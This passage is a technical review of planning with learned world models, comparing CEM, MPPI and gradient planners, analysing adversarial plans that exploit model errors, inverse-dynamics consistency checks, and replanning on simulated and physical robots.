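Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of candidates separately from the rest of the search. At each state they took 128 candidates from CEM's final iteration, executed them all, and let the planner choose from subsets of different sizes. As the subsets grew, choices based on true outcomes kept improving, while choices based on predictions soon stopped improving. In 28% to 94% of states, depending on the task and model, prediction error led the planner to choose a candidate whose result missed the best candidate's by more than a quarter of the success radius. This standard is strict, and many of these choices would still have solved the task.

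### The mislabelled Wall recordings

The two highest adversarial rates come from the DINO-WM model trained on the Wall recordings whose position labels do not match the images. That model predicts only half the movement an action causes, so planners choose actions that are too large. *Search or Scoring?* independently reports that the agent in this simulator moves twice as far as commanded.

Fine-tuning on positions corrected with the simulator reduced CEM's adversarial rate to 5% and raised its success rate from 39% to 82%. Tian and colleagues made another version without the simulator by reading the positions from the images, which gave a success rate of 85% and an adversarial rate of 3%. The two versions differ by only about four problems, which could easily be chance.

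Most of the adversarial plans on Wall therefore result from a single labeling error. The Wall results show that sampling planners will exploit such an error, but they are a poor guide to the rates for models trained on correct data. The other high rates remain unexplained. Tian and colleagues report no comparable fault in the data for Reacher, where CEM lost 47% of its solved problems, or for Cube.

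CEM can also do well with the faulty model if some of its initial samples are recorded action sequences. *Search or Scoring?* replaced 100 of the 300 random samples in CEM's first iteration with recorded sequences whose start and end positions resembled those of the problem. CEM then solved 59 of 64 Wall problems, compared with 39 when it used only random samples. A likely reason is that the recorded sequences contain no oversized actions, so the search starts far from the plans that exploit the fault.

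### Missed plans and overrated plans

In *Search or Scoring?*, Cai and colleagues distinguish plans that the search misses from plans that the model ranks wrongly. They take an action sequence known to solve the problem and compute its predicted cost. If this cost is lower than that of every candidate CEM tried, the search missed a plan that scores better than any it found. Otherwise, the model gave at least one of CEM's candidates a cost at least as low as that of a plan that works. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that CEM may miss the best plan, because it isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum of a cost function with several local minima.

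On PushT, most failures were missed plans, meaning the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 9,000 of CEM's candidates. CEM failed on 34 of 96 problems with DINO-WM, and 29 of those failures were missed plans. With JEPA-WM, 23 of 28 were. On 112 Metaworld problems, CEM failed on 67 with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, but none were missed plans. In every failure, at least one candidate had a predicted cost no higher than the known solution's.

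The Metaworld failures resemble adversarial plans. With DINO-WM, the CEM candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 problems, and its true cost was always higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. When *Search or Scoring?* compared a successful plan with a failed one for the same problem, the true cost ranked the two correctly in 98% of cases, but the predicted cost did so in only 25%, which is worse than chance.

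More search therefore has different effects on the two tasks. Using four times as many samples raised the number of PushT problems solved from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems with each model, but the number solved went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM. Both changes are small enough to be chance. The rank correlation between the change in predicted cost and the change in true cost on PushT was 0.51 with DINO-WM and 0.24 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld it was about zero. Searching less did not help on Metaworld either. On 28 other problems, whenever a search with only 450 candidates failed, it had still found plans that the model rated at least as highly as the known solution.

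PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the comparison alone does not show that model error is responsible. *Search or Scoring?* tested this by storing the predictor's weights with fewer bits, which makes its predictions less accurate, while keeping the PushT problems and the planner the same. With DINO-WM at full precision, CEM failed through an overrated plan on 6% of 32 problems. The share rose to 38% at six bits, 59% at five and 91% at four. JEPA-WM tolerated lower precision better, reaching 25% at four bits and 100% at three. With DINO-WM, overrated plans were also involved in a larger share of failures when goals were twice as far away (13 of 25) than at the usual distance (3 of 20).

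On Wall, *Search or Scoring?* at first seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. CEM failed on 25 of 64 problems. In 19 of those failures, a scripted path through the door had at most half the predicted cost of CEM's lowest-cost final candidate, so by this test most of the failures happened because CEM missed a better plan.

The two studies compare the failing plan with different alternatives. Tian and colleagues use a working plan that CEM found earlier, which may have ended only just inside the success region. The failing plan's predicted cost can be lower than that plan's but higher than that of the scripted path used in the other study. In that case, CEM failed to find an excellent plan and also replaced an adequate one with a plan whose cost the model underestimated. The planners also used different numbers of elites, 10 in one study and 30 in the other, and neither study applied the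 other's test to its own failures.

### Why CEM showed almost no gap on PointMaze

Agrawal and colleagues measured CEM's near-zero model-simulator gap only in PointMaze. Tian and colleagues used the same numbers of samples, elites and iterations there and also found no adversarial plans, and CEM solved all 50 problems. Lu and colleagues left PointMaze out of their tests of DINO-WM because using the model to choose among CEM's candidates already gave nearly the best possible choice in most states.

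The three studies therefore agree that predicted cost is a good guide to the plans CEM considers in PointMaze, so the task cannot be used to test how CEM behaves when the model ranks plans badly. The planners did differ there, since gradient descent produced a large gap on the same problems with the same model. Boney and colleagues saw a similar difference in Half-cheetah, where both Adam and CEM exploited the model, Adam more than CEM. Sampling was safer in both comparisons, but the results on Wall, Reacher and Metaworld show that it does not always avoid adversarial plans.

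### Comparing sampling with gradient descent

Tian and colleagues did not test a gradient planner, so their adversarial rates cannot show whether CEM is safer than Adam. Success rates cannot show this either. *Search or Scoring?* ran each planner on 96 PushT problems with two models. Out of 192 attempts each, CEM solved 130, gradient descent 18 and MPPI 3. MPPI had no published settings for this task and ran mostly on defaults, which probably explains its result. A low success rate also does not show whether the model overrated the plans or the search got stuck.

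*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. In its task, a simulated robot with two controls must reach a series of goals without touching any hazards. Younger's planner starts from the result of a small MPPI search. It uses the model's gradients to build a simpler approximation of the problem around the current plan, solves that with a standard solver, and repeats the process from the new plan. The comparison planners, MPPI and CEM, drew 128 times as many samples so that they took the same amount of time.

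The model overestimated the return under every planner, and by no more under the gradient-based planner than under the others. The gradient-based planner, which started from a sampled plan, hit a hazard in 21% of episodes and each sampling planner in 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the sampled starting plan, the gradient-based planner hit a hazard in 58% of episodes. Most of these collisions were not adversarial, because for every planner at least 93% of them followed a plan that the model predicted would break the safety limit.

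This is evidence that a gradient planner need not exploit a model more than a sampling planner does, but the conditions favoured gradients. Younger built the networks to be smooth, limited their slopes in the main comparison, and restricted how far each step could move the plan. A ten-step plan also had only 20 numbers, so by the earlier dimension argument, a gradient step would exploit a linear error only about four and a half times as effectively as a random step.

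A direct test would run Adam, CEM and MPPI on the same models and problems, start them from the same plans, and execute their plans throughout the search. It should compare true costs at equal predicted cost, because the planners lower the predicted cost at different speeds. At the same predicted cost, CEM's plans will have lower true costs than Adam's if sampling avoids narrow errors, and the same true costs if sampling is only slower.

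Wall would be a useful task for this test because it has both a model trained on faulty labels and a corrected one. The label fault should mislead all three planners, and any difference that remained with the corrected model would have to come from other errors. Adding PointMaze would check Agrawal and colleagues' result, and a task with many more controls would test whether the advantage of sampling grows with the length of the plan. The simulation time is manageable, since executing 30 plans for each of the 148 Wall problems would take 4,440 runs per planner, or about five and a half hours at 4.5 seconds each.

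## Whether a bad plan can be detected before it is carried out

An adversarial plan has a low predicted cost, so that cost cannot be used to detect it, but some other score might work. The agent could compute that score once, for the finished plan, and refuse to act if it is too high. The planner could also add the score to its objective, as methods that keep plans close to past data do. It would then search for plans with both a low predicted cost and a low score, and if the score comes from a neural network, the search may exploit that network's errors too.

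### Denoisers and detectors of adversarial images

Boney and colleagues saw this problem in their own proposal. They write that any network meant to stop the planner from exploiting the model will have weaknesses that planning will also exploit. However, they argue that planning will not exploit the inaccuracies of the denoising autoencoder, whose correction points towards more familiar plans, because the autoencoder learns the gradient of the log-probability directly, unlike most density models.

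Their experiments do not quite match this argument. Because Boney and colleagues also differentiated through the denoiser $g$, their planner followed, for each window $x$ of the plan, the slope

$$\nabla \| g(x) - x \|^2 = 2\,\big(J_g(x) - I\big)^\top \big(g(x) - x\big)$$

where $J_g$ is the denoiser's Jacobian. This slope depends on how the network's output changes with its input, which can be wrong even where the output itself is right. Following it downhill can lead to any window that the network reproduces unchanged, familiar or not. CEM uses only the size of the correction, so the argument does not cover CEM either.

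The network's output can also be wrong. In the reactor experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03 in each of a window's 65 scaled numbers. The noisy training examples therefore lay about 0.24 from the recorded windows, and the network had to extrapolate beyond that distance. The penalised plan still worked when executed after 10,000 steps of Adam. This was a demanding test, but it covered only one plan.

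Research on images gives more reason to doubt that bad plans can be detected. *MagNet* (2017) describes a defence that also relies on denoising autoencoders. It rejects an image if the autoencoder changes it too much, which is nearly the same quantity as Boney and colleagues' penalty, and passes the rest through an autoencoder before classifying them. On handwritten digits, it raised a classifier's accuracy from 0% to 99.5% under one strong attack that took no account of the defence. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports an attack that accounted for the defence by optimising images against a separate set of autoencoders. At least 99% of the resulting images got past MagNet.

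Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors. All ten failed once the attack's loss function included them, though two still made attacks noticeably harder on simple datasets. One detector adds a class for adversarial images to the classifier. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial images made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the added class together, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than before.

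None of those detectors learned the gradient of the log-probability, which Boney and colleagues rely on. Score-based diffusion models do learn it, and one defence uses such a model to clean images before a classifier sees them. The classifier still labelled 70.64% of small colour images correctly under an earlier attack designed for this defence, but the stronger attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered that to 46.88%. A network that learns the gradient directly can therefore still be exploited by optimisation, although the defence remained partly effective. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) makes the general argument stated in its title.

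These results apply only partly to planning. A planner with a penalty in its objective is like an attacker who knows the detector. But an attacker succeeds only by causing a wrong label, whereas a planner minimizes cost, and genuine plans can also have a low cost. A penalty can therefore be useful even if some adversarial plans would avoid it, as long as the search usually finds a genuine plan instead.

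### Why a normal-looking prediction reveals so little

Tian and colleagues tested scores in the easier setting, where the planner does not optimise against them. They took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and looked at the plans from later iterations, some of which still worked while others had turned adversarial. The table gives, for each score, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial plan scores higher than a randomly chosen one that still worked, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

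| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | Prediction | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | Prediction | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | Prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action | Actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | Actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Even the best figure, 0.63, is too low to be very useful. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected one genuine plan in ten would catch only about one adversarial plan in five.

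The novelty scores fail because the search has already made the prediction look right. Suppose a score $u$ depends only on the final predicted state and changes by at most $L_u$ per unit of distance. Then for every plan $a$

$$\big| u(\hat z_{H+1}) - u(z_g) \big| \;\le\; L_u \sqrt{\hat c(a)}$$

As the predicted cost falls, every plan's score approaches that of the goal, which looks normal because it is the encoding of a real image. During CEM's search, the predicted cost drops by a factor of 30 to 200, which tightens the bound on the difference between the two scores by a factor of about 5 to 14 for both adversarial and genuine plans.

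Scoring the whole rollout provides more information than scoring only the final state, because the search does not pull the intermediate states directly towards the goal. But if an adversarial plan and a genuine one have the same predicted states, no function of those states can tell them apart. The plans differ in whether their actions would really produce those states, so a useful check has to compare the actions with the states.

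Observing the outcome makes detection much easier. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that generate a future and the actions for it together. They executed the actions and measured how closely the result matched the predicted future. For two models, this measure predicted episode success with scores of 0.77 and 0.88, on the same scale as the table. These scores exclude tasks where failed episodes matched better than successful ones. In those tasks, such as turning on a tap, the robot often stalled, and the model could easily predict a motionless scene.

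### Reading the actions back

An inverse-dynamics network can be used to check a plan's actions against its predicted states before anything is executed. The network infers the action that led from one state to the next. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) applies it to every predicted transition in a candidate plan. The inferred action should match the one the planner gave the world model, a condition the paper calls cycle action consistency, and any mismatch is added to the planning cost. In tests with four world models and six tasks, including pushing objects, handling deformable ones and visual navigation, adding this term consistently improved planning. The method also matched the accuracy of ordinary planning with substantially less computation.

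The approach assumes that actions are easier to infer than states are to predict, which is plausible because a block of actions contains far fewer numbers than a latent state. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses the same asymmetry to improve world models. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies a similar check to models that generate actions and futures together, ranking candidates by how well each proposed action agrees with the robot motion inferred from the imagined future.

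Tian and colleagues' version, the round-trip check, differs from ACID mainly in what the network infers. Their network $h_\phi$ learns from encodings of real images to output $S(a_t)$, the sum of the five actions in block $a_t$. The planner then computes a mismatch $r$ for each candidate and adds it to the predicted cost:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| h_\phi(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - S(a_t) \big\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a)$$

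Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration. The ratio, which Tian and colleagues take from ACID, puts both terms on the same scale, so at $\beta = 1$ the mismatch affects the ranking as much as the predicted cost does. A genuine plan whose predicted cost is half a standard deviation higher than an adversarial plan's then still ranks above it if the genuine plan's mismatch is more than half a standard deviation lower.

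The network is small, with two hidden layers of 512 units. It trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

### Why only the sum of five actions can be recovered

On Wall and TwoRoom, apart from collisions, the agent's movement over a block of five actions depends almost entirely on their sum. The blocks $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ lead to the same place, so the states before and after the block are not enough to determine which one the agent used. A network that predicts all five actions from those states minimizes squared error by outputting the average of the blocks consistent with them. If the recorded actions follow no particular pattern within a block, this average divides the sum equally among the five actions.

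Because of this, a check on single actions can penalize a genuine plan more than an adversarial one. Suppose a genuine plan uses the block $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and its predicted states show a movement of 1. The network estimates 0.2 for every action, so the squared mismatch is $0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$. An adversarial plan uses five actions of 0.4, which add up to 2, but its predicted states also show a movement of only 1. The estimates are again 0.2, so the mismatch is $5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.2$. The adversarial plan gets the smaller penalty because its actions are evenly spread. If the check compares the sums of the actions instead, the mismatch is 0 for the genuine plan and 1 for the adversarial plan.

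In general, the squared mismatch between a guess $\hat b$ and a block $a_t$ of $k$ actions splits into two parts:

$$\| \hat b - a_t \|^2 = \frac{1}{k} \big\| S(\hat b) - S(a_t) \big\|^2 + \big\| \hat b^{\perp} - a_t^{\perp} \big\|^2$$

where $\perp$ means that the average has been subtracted from each action. The round-trip check keeps only the first part, because the second penalises genuine plans for details that the states do not contain.

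Measurements on TwoRoom support this. A network that inferred the sum explained 96% of its variance on validation data, while one that inferred single actions did no better than always guessing the mean. Giving the single-action network more than twenty times as many parameters hardly helped. In planning with the single-action check, raising the weight $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the success rate on all three tasks that Tian and colleagues compared, including a drop from 64% to 52% on Wall. With the sum, the success rate changed by at most four percentage points.

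The sum is not enough on every task. On Reacher the actions are torques on the joints, so their order matters as well. The encoder can also discard the information that a check needs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, consider two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ that lead from one state to visibly different results. If the encoder gives both results the same latent state, and the actions occur with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, then any inverse-dynamics network has an average squared error of at least

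$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d_a} \, \| a_1 - a_2 \|^2$$

where $d_a$ is the number of values in an action. For equally likely actions of 1 and −1, the error is at least 1, which is no better than guessing zero every time. The world model can still predict these transitions perfectly, so its prediction loss gives no warning that a check would fail.

### Where the check helped and where it did harm

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of single plans with and without the round-trip check.

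| Task | World model | Planner | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 39 | 76 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 24 | 55 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 71 | 75 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 56 | 94 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 64 | 79 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 62 | 72 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 37 | 41 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 77 | 81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 86 | 80 |
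| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 82 | 81 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 67 | 52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 92 | 88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 100 | 92 |

On Wall with DINO-WM, the check cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% and brought CEM close to the 82% it reaches with a model trained on corrected labels. The inverse-dynamics network was trained on the same recordings as the faulty model. It probably does not share the fault because the recorded actions agree with the images and only the stored positions are wrong.

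Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble penalty on Wall, scaled in the same way as the round-trip check. It raised CEM's success only to 61% and requires running five predictors.

The check helped most where the planner had often replaced working plans with adversarial ones. It brought no significant gain in the last six rows of the table, where the adversarial rate was 8% or less. This is partly because the planner already solved every PointMaze problem, so no gain was possible there. With the check, it solved four fewer of the 50 problems, which could be chance. The largest drop, on PushT with JEPA-WM, was about ten problems. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems before deciding whether to use the check. Measuring that rate requires executing plans, so a simulator or real trials are still needed.

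PushT may be a poor fit for any check of this kind. The action moves the pusher directly, but the block moves only when the pusher touches it. A network can infer the action from the pusher alone, so a plan can pass the check even if the model has mispredicted where the block goes. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) also reports that training world models with an inverse-dynamics signal has limits on PushT, where the actions only weakly control the state that matters for the task. Indirect control cannot be the whole explanation, because the cube in the Cube task also moves only when the robot arm moves it, and the check helped there.

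Tian and colleagues also ran longer CEM searches with the inverse-dynamics check. On Wall, doubling the iterations from 30 to 60 lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%, about the same drop as without it. On Cube and TwoRoom, success with the check hardly changed. The Wall result suggests that a long enough search can find plans that satisfy both the world model and the inverse-dynamics network but still fail.

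### When a model's predictions contain their own action code

An inverse-dynamics network can recover the planned action from a predicted state even when the prediction is wrong. The world model receives the action as an input, so it can encode the action in the predicted state in a way that real states do not. In the extreme case, it might copy the action into a few coordinates of the latent state that barely affect the planning cost. An inverse-dynamics network trained on such predictions would recover every action perfectly, so every plan would pass a check that compares the recovered action with the planned one, including plans whose real outcome is quite different from the prediction.

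Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for this effect. For each world model, they trained one inverse-dynamics network on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then tested each on both kinds. This gives four errors:

| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real transitions | $D_{T,T}$ | $D_{T,P}$ |
| Trained on predicted transitions | $D_{P,T}$ | $D_{P,P}$ |

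If $D_{P,P}$ is small and $D_{P,T}$ is large, the predictions contain an action code that does not work on real transitions. Several models showed this pattern after Chen and colleagues trained them to make actions easy to read from their predictions. On PushT, this training made actions much easier to read from predictions ($D_{P,P}$ fell from 0.17 to 0.01) but hardly any easier to read from real transitions ($D_{T,T}$ fell from 0.18 to 0.17).

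The round-trip check uses a network trained on real images, so $D_{T,P}$ matters more for it than $D_{P,P}$. For the ordinary LeWM models, $D_{T,P}$ differed from $D_{T,T}$ by less than 4% on all three tasks, which suggests that a network trained on real transitions also works on predicted ones. But Chen and colleagues measured these errors on recorded actions. A planner searches through many other actions and may find some whose predicted transitions the network gets wrong.

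A separate action code does not necessarily make planning worse. Models trained so that actions could be read from their predictions solved slightly more problems than the original LeWM models, with success rising from 96% to 100% on PushT and from 74% to 78% on Cube. Making actions easier to read from real transitions helped more on Cube, where success rose to 84%. The ATM results show that a model can pass an internal check even when its predictions are wrong, but they do not show that this happened in Tian and colleagues' tests.

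*FICReg* takes a similar precaution during training. It trains an inverse-dynamics network on real transitions and freezes it before using it to correct the world model's predictions, because a network trained together with the encoder could learn shortcuts. The frozen network would probably be a weaker check at planning time, since the world model has already been trained to satisfy it.

### Ranking candidates, and searching by gradient

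Tian and colleagues do not claim that their check can recognise a bad plan on its own. That would require a threshold that works for every problem, but the mismatch also depends on the starting state, the distance to the goal and how accurate the network is in that part of the environment. The candidates in one CEM iteration share a problem and starting state, so much of this variation cancels when the planner compares them.

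A weak score can also be useful for ranking because it can be applied repeatedly. A score with a correlation of only 0.3 with how much the model underestimates a plan's cost would be too weak to judge one plan. But keeping the tenth of the candidates with the lowest scores would reduce the average underestimate by about half a standard deviation, and CEM selects again in every iteration. Tian and colleagues measured the combined effect on Wall. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost between candidates was real with the check, compared with 44% without it.

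Ranking still works only if at least one candidate is good and the score helps identify it. Ruan and colleagues sampled several futures from the same model and ranked each by how closely it agreed with the others. This raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. Like an ensemble penalty, this ranking misses errors that all the futures share.

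Tian and colleagues tested their check only with CEM and MPPI, and it may protect a gradient planner less. The actions affect the mismatch through both the planned sum and the predicted states from which the network estimates that sum. A gradient planner can lower the mismatch by correcting the plan, but it can also change the predicted states until the network outputs the planned sum, which amounts to an adversarial attack on the network through the world model. By the earlier dimension argument, a gradient step in a plan of 50 numbers exploits a linear error about seven times as effectively as a random step of the same size. A planner such as LatCo, which also adjusts the latent states directly, would have thousands more numbers to adjust in such an attack.

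One possible defence is to treat the network's reading as a constant during backpropagation. The gradient of the mismatch would then only pull the planned sum towards the reading, much as GRASP's stop-gradient prevents the optimiser from tuning its virtual states. The gradient of the predicted cost would still pass through the world model, so the planner could drift into regions where the reading is wrong. A suitable test, following Carlini and Wagner's standard for image detectors, would be to search for plans with both low predicted cost and low mismatch, execute them, and count how many fail.

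## Whether replanning removes the harm

An adversarial plan that passes every check may still do little damage if the agent soon replans. Boney and colleagues agree that replanning works better in practice than executing a whole plan, but argue that it can also worsen exploitation of the model.

### Single plans and replanned episodes

The table compares success rates, in percent, with and without replanning. The figures for Adam come from the first version of the study by Agrawal and colleagues, and those for CEM from Tian and colleagues. The last column is the drop in the failure rate divided by the single-plan failure rate.

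| Task | World model | Planner | Single plan | With replanning | Drop in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | Adam | 54 | 76 | 48 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Adam | 24 | 68 | 58 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Adam | 10 | 80 | 78 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 39 | 88 | 80 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 77 | 85 | 35 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 64 | 70 | 17 |

Success rose in every row, but other settings changed along with replanning. In the Adam experiments, the single search ran for 300 gradient steps, while the replanning agent ran ten searches of 100 steps each, with a different learning rate. The replanning agent also carried out ten blocks of actions instead of five, so it had twice as long to reach the goal. Some of its extra successes may come from the shorter searches or the extra time.

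The Wall result for CEM has a similar problem. The single plan came from a search of 30 iterations, but the released replanning protocol stops each search after ten, before CEM's plans get worse. Tian and colleagues report that the first of these shorter searches solved 54% of the problems and that the second plan raised this to 88%. So 15 of the 49 percentage points of improvement came before the agent replanned. The second plan solved about three-quarters of the problems that the first had failed, a higher rate than the first plan's, perhaps because a failed plan often leaves the agent closer to the goal.

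Zhou and colleagues' older comparison on Wall probably understates the gain, because their 74% for single CEM plans looks too high. Agrawal and colleagues could not reproduce that figure and measured 32%, much closer to the 39% in the table.

On Cube, replanning raised success to only 70%, compared with 68% from stopping a single search at its best iteration. A second plan evidently solves few of the problems that the first one fails to solve. The failed plan may have dropped the cube somewhere awkward, or the model may make the same kind of mistake again.

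The round-trip check compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. If a second plan always made up for an adversarial first one, adding this check to each search would not change the final success rate. The check raised success only from 88% to 89% on Wall, but from 70% to 81% on Cube, so bad plans were still causing the agent to fail many problems there. Adversarial retraining also improved gradient planning with replanning, so replanning had not removed every failure.

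Even on Wall, the check helped the agent reach the goal sooner. The first plan solved 66% of the problems with the check and 54% without it. So the planner without the check, which had an 88% success rate, still failed on its first plan almost half the time. That failure rate may be acceptable for a point moving between two rooms, but not for a machine that can break something on its first attempt.

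### Starting from the previous plan

Replanning takes less computation if each search starts from what remains of the last plan, which is called a warm start. The planner drops the action it has just executed, shifts the others forward and adds a new action at the end. Boney and colleagues point out that this amounts to "iterating more per action", which gives the optimiser more time to exploit the model.

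Continuing each search from the last one can greatly increase the number of gradient steps an action receives before the agent executes it. In Half-cheetah, the planner looks 30 actions ahead, and the listed setting is ten Adam steps per search. An action that enters at the end of the plan would therefore go through 30 searches and receive 300 gradient steps, compared with ten if every search started fresh.

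A planner can limit this build-up by keeping only part of the old plan. Spieler and Behnke start each action from a mixture, with weight $\rho$ on the action from the previous search and $1-\rho$ on a new proposal from the learned policy. Suppose that the proposal stays the same and each search moves the action by an amount $g$ towards an error in the model. After $m$ searches, the action has moved away from the proposal by

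$$g\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{m-1})$$

The total after 30 searches is $30g$ with $\rho = 1$, as in an ordinary warm start, but it never reaches $2g$ with $\rho = 0.5$. The fresh proposals repeatedly pull the plan back, much like the penalties that keep plans close to past data.

New observations also counteract the build-up. They replace a predicted state with a real one, and the inherited plan may no longer score well from there. The search can then correct the plan if it has enough iterations and the model is accurate near the new state.

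The experiments do not show which effect is stronger. In Half-cheetah, Adam without a penalty failed even with replanning after every action. But Adam also exploited the model in single plans, and Boney and colleagues did not compare warm starts with fresh ones, so the warm start may not have caused the failure.

Spieler and Behnke's results show that a warm start can help when the optimiser does little at each step. Their planner takes one gradient step per decision and looks three actions ahead, so each action gets only about three gradient steps before it is executed. Reusing earlier actions was especially important when the agent used the planner during training. In some environments, more gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered performance, which they suspect was due to model errors. That drop is consistent with Boney and colleagues' concern, although Spieler and Behnke's objective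 also penalised uncertainty and the starting plans came from a trained policy.

### Failures that a new plan cannot repair

Replanning comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible. In Boney and colleagues' reactor, the optimised plan broke the pressure limit at which the plant shuts down. The plan set the valves every six minutes, so a replanning controller would have had many chances to detect the rising pressure. Boney and colleagues executed the plan without feedback, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a controller could have reacted in time.

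Benchmarks can miss this kind of harm. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests latent world models on a robot arm and counts the pick-and-place task as solved if the object ends up at its target, however often the arm dropped it on the way. That is reasonable for a foam block but would be a poor measure for a wine glass. The paper's object-lifting task is stricter because the arm has to be holding the object in the air when the episode ends.

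A second plan may also fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose an agent is a distance $d$ from its goal, and every action moves it $r$ times as far as the model predicts. The planner chooses actions that cover $d$ in the model, so the agent really moves $rd$. If it executes $n$ whole plans one after another, its remaining distance is

$$|1 - r|^n \, d$$

With $r = 1.5$, each plan halves the distance. With $r = 2$, the agent overshoots by the full distance every time and never gets closer. If the agent executes only the first fifth of each plan, and the plan consists of equal steps, each plan multiplies the remaining distance by $|1 - r/5|$. With $r = 2$, ten plans leave 0.6% of the original distance. Frequent observation can correct an error that occurs in every prediction, as long as the actions still point in the right direction.

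The labelling fault in the released Wall model causes an error of this size in every search, yet most second plans succeeded. The error does less harm on Wall in practice than calculated, probably because the model also learned the correct rate of movement from the images and because the agent only has to stop near the goal.

Errors about obstacles can be harder to correct. If the model predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the agent will walk up to it, observe that it is still on the wrong side, and plan to walk through again. A sampling planner might find a door on a later attempt, but a gradient planner that always begins from the same actions will return the same plan as long as the agent stays where it is.

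Replanning also has to be fast enough for the environment. Agrawal and colleagues report that on PushT, one search takes from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradient descent, and from a few minutes to more than half an hour with CEM. A simulator can be paused during the search, and a robot arm can often hold still, but a car moving at three metres per second would travel 180 metres in a minute. Other planners are much faster. Spieler and Behnke's takes about 18 milliseconds per decision on a simple simulated task, but it uses a smaller model and relies heavily on a trained policy.

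### Tests on physical robots

The most detailed test of gradient planning on real machines is in *Gradient-Based Trajectory Optimization With Learned Dynamics* (2022), which predates the current image-based models. Sukhija, Köhler and colleagues trained networks on about 25 minutes of recordings from Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot and 15 minutes from a radio-controlled car. They then planned by gradient descent through these networks, starting from several random action sequences and keeping the best result.

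The robots first executed whole plans without replanning. Spot had to run a 150-step zigzag, which took 7.5 seconds and required 450 control values. The car had to park, reverse and turn while drifting, in plans of 40 or 60 steps. The table shows the average difference between the planned and actual positions.

| Manoeuvre | Runs | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Spot, zigzag on normal floor | 4 | 0.31 |
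| Spot, zigzag with socks on its feet | 4 | 0.24 |
| Car, parallel parking | 20 | 0.38 |
| Car, fast reverse | 20 | 0.21 |
| Car, drifting turn | 20 | 0.37 |

The socks made the floor slippery, and the network for that test had 15 minutes of additional data. On the normal floor, the error was about a fifth of that of a simple model that assumed Spot moves exactly as commanded.

These results show that gradient descent can find long plans that roughly work on real hardware, even without feedback, but not how much the search exploited the model. The position error combines ordinary prediction error with any extra error caused by exploitation. To separate the two, Sukhija and colleagues would have had to run equally long action sequences that no optimiser had chosen and compare the errors. They mention exploitation as a known problem and leave remedies such as denoising autoencoders to future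 work.

Several design choices probably made exploitation less likely. The robots followed a given reference path, and the cost function penalised large inputs and abrupt changes, which would have discouraged a plan like the one that failed in the reactor. The networks also used smooth activation functions. For the car, these gave less noisy gradients and smoother controls than the more common ReLU function, which has a kink at zero.

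Sukhija and colleagues then raced the car on a track, replanning 20 times a second and looking 20 steps ahead, and it beat a human expert's lap time. For this test they estimated the gradients by changing the inputs slightly and comparing the predictions, which they could do in parallel, instead of using backpropagation. They conclude that feedback can compensate for the model's inaccuracies. That is plausible, but they did not test racing without replanning, or parking and drifting with replanning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

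*V-JEPA 2* (2025) used a world model that predicts image features to control two Franka arms in different laboratories. The system planned from goal images with CEM and replanned as the arms moved. The arms reached a target position in every trial, but grasped a cup in only 65% of trials and a box in 25%. Replanning did not prevent every failure, but the success rates do not show whether the failed plans were adversarial. The paper mentions gradient-based planning only as a possible future improvement.

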